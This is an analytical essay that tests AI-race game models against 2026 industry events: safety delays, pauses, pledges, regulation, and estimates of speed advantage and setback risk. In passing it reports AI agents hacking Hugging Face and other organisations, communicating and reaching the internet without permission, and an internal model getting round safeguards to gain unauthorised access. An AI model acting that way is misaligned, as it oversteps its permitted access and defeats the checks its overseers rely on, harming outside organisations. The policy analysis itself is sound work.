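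Developers may also limit what outside investigators can see. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Is Safe play free of risk?

Developers in the baseline race can avoid setbacks entirely by playing Safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei likewise argues that the probability of disaster depends on developers' choices and isn't fixed. He thinks careful training, good safeguards and a willingness to hold a model back can make the risk very small, though never zero.

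Critics doubt that this is enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. The record of 2026 gives this doubt some support, since Anthropic presents itself as a careful developer and its models still broke into three organisations.

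A company may also not know which action it is taking. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp how serious this was, and the tests resumed.

Safe play becomes less attractive if it carries its own risk. Suppose an Always Safe developer loses everything in 10 per cent of short races. With s = 1.5, all-Safe is then better for the developers only when the risk from Unsafe play is above 0.40, up from 0.33, and Safe play prevails only when that risk is above 0.80, up from 0.78. The dilemma zone narrows slightly because less effective precautions are also worth less to the group. This is a reason to improve the precautions before making everyone adopt them.

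### How much time does safety take?

The assumption that safety slows development fits 2026 well. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

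If a generation of AI models takes six months to build, a rival that skips such a six-week delay is about 1.23 times as fast. In a short race, developers are then better off all playing Safe when the probability of a setback is above 0.19, and Safe play prevails when it is above 0.73. If a generation takes a year, the speed advantage falls to 1.12 and the thresholds to 0.10 and 0.70. As long as any lead is enough to win, speed advantages this small make the innovation zone narrow and the dilemma zone wide.

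The calculation is only an illustration. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and made up for part of Anthropic's delay. But the company had also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. The six weeks do not include the slowdown from these moves.

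A rule can increase the reward for breaking it by slowing the companies that comply. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The longer Chinese version of UA.News' article, *六周的暂停期与"上限"限制*, says that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days at first. If a 90-day wait added 90 days to a six-month project, a company that ignored the rule would be about 1.5 times as fast as one that complied, which is the speed advantage in most of the papers' examples. The real delay would be shorter, because other research could continue during the wait.

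Safety may also bring commercial benefits that the baseline race leaves out. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rival companies became much more interested in that practice once candidates told them this was the reason. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. He gives no figures for either claim, and he also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

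Investors' reactions are hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the November announcement, but that day a broker also began covering the company with a favourable rating, and the company joined an MSCI share index. Forlini expected the handling of the Hugging Face incident to affect the price of OpenAI's planned share listing.

Extra customers could pay for the safety work in a long race, which would remove the dilemma. In a short race, recruits could matter more, because good researchers can make a careful company faster. Amodei's account doesn't show that this gain outweighs the delays.

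### Do developers respond to one another?

Anthropic moved closer to Conditionally Safe play in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, ended its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. A report summarised by Fudan University makes the usual argument against an unconditional pledge, that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without making the technology safer. It proposes that leading laboratories in several countries pause together, with verification.

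The pauses later that year do not fit any of the baseline strategies well. OpenAI paused in August after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company delayed training again in September, after an internal model got round safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. In both cases OpenAI responded to its own accident, while developers in the model respond only to a rival's last move or to the success of others. Anthropic's delay in November came from foresight rather than imitation and, according to Amodei, did not follow an incident.

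Companies respond to each other's statements. In an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, AI company employees asked the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (thezvi) describes how the Hugging Face incident sharpened the debate that followed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's call for one on 12 September. In November, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposals within hours of Amodei's second essay.

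An endorsement is easy to give, however, and in the models only actions affect the outcome. People in the race experiment tended to play Unsafe after a rival had done so. The events of 2026 don't show whether companies match one another's precautions in the same way, because OpenAI had its own reasons to pause.

A company's position in the race may also matter. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the call to slow down came from Anthropic, the company that was winning. This fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader that knows the size of its lead can take more safety precautions. If that is the explanation, Anthropic's caution could fade when a rival catches up. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the field by being ahead.

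Reciprocity should work better in this industry than in the baseline short race, where a developer that falls half a step behind never recovers. Anthropic's six-week delay is close to the median time that a model stays in first place, and companies have often regained first place after losing it. A company can therefore take precautions, see whether others follow, and still compete if they don't. This makes the dilemma easier to escape, unless one company takes a lead that the others never close.

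### Pledges and penalties

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary. Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to one Anthropic had already taken, giving independent evaluators access to the company like that of employees. A voluntary accord like this resembles the safety pledge modeled by Han and colleagues, but without the punishment. In their model, a pledge without punishment achieves almost nothing.

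The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because a company caught breaking a public promise could lose customers, staff or investors even without a formal penalty. Evaluators inside the company make a broken promise more likely to be discovered. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, they would be free to publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security.

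OpenAI's November proposal also names no consequences for a company that breaks the rules, according to UA.News. OpenAI's leaders want to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence and to raise the limits as safety methods improve. They also propose to track progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes it hard to compare different companies' models.

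In the model, two developers can agree to be Safe without anyone's permission. Real pledges are harder to make in one respect, because competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, and Amodei suggests limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Until that is settled, companies could face legal penalties for making a pledge that nobody enforces.

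The European Union's binding rules allow it to fine providers of general-purpose AI whether or not they have promised anything, so they are closer to the unconditional penalty and carry the same danger of over-regulation if the risk is low. Another binding rule, Illinois's SB 315, concerns annual audits, which correspond to detection in the models. If leads continue to last about seven weeks, first place could change several times between audits.

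Amodei's proposal for a federal law most resembles the regulatory market modelled by Bova and colleagues. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test AI models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. The ban would come before the developer could collect the prize, as a penalty must in the pledge models. The resemblance is incomplete because the outcome in Bova and colleagues' model depends on how the government pays private regulators, and the published outlines of the proposal don't specify this.

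A company that helps write the rules may also use them against its rivals, like the Punishers who profit from slowing others down. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, arguing that companies usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI is public and voters are wary of the industry.

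Of the models' assumptions, reliable punishment has the least support in the voluntary commitments of 2026. Without such punishment, a dilemma is more likely to persist than the pledge models suggest. Amodei similarly says that only a law can ensure that companies comply widely.

### Measuring speed, risk and the prize

These comparisons suggest directions for s, p_r and B/W, but not values. The six-week delay suggests a speed advantage of about 1.2, compared with about four in Bova and colleagues' illustration. At their assumed setback probability of 0.5, a short race falls in the innovation zone if the advantage is four but in the dilemma zone if it is 1.2, so uncertainty about speed alone could reverse the advice on regulation.

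To estimate s, a researcher would need to know how long similar projects take with and without a particular precaution. Anthropic's delay gives only half of this comparison, and it covers several precautions at once.

The setback probability, p_r, is even harder to estimate. Anthropic's search of 141,000 test runs found three organisations that its models had hacked, but these were individual test runs rather than whole development races, and none of the incidents made the company lose everything. Estimating p_r would require counting whole projects that skipped precautions, including those that went unnoticed because they had no accident.

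For the prize, Karpf mentions Anthropic's claim of a $30 trillion market. That figure is the potential sales of the whole market, which several companies may share, and Anthropic presented it while preparing to sell stock. B/W also depends on how long the race lasts, and there is no agreed finish line.
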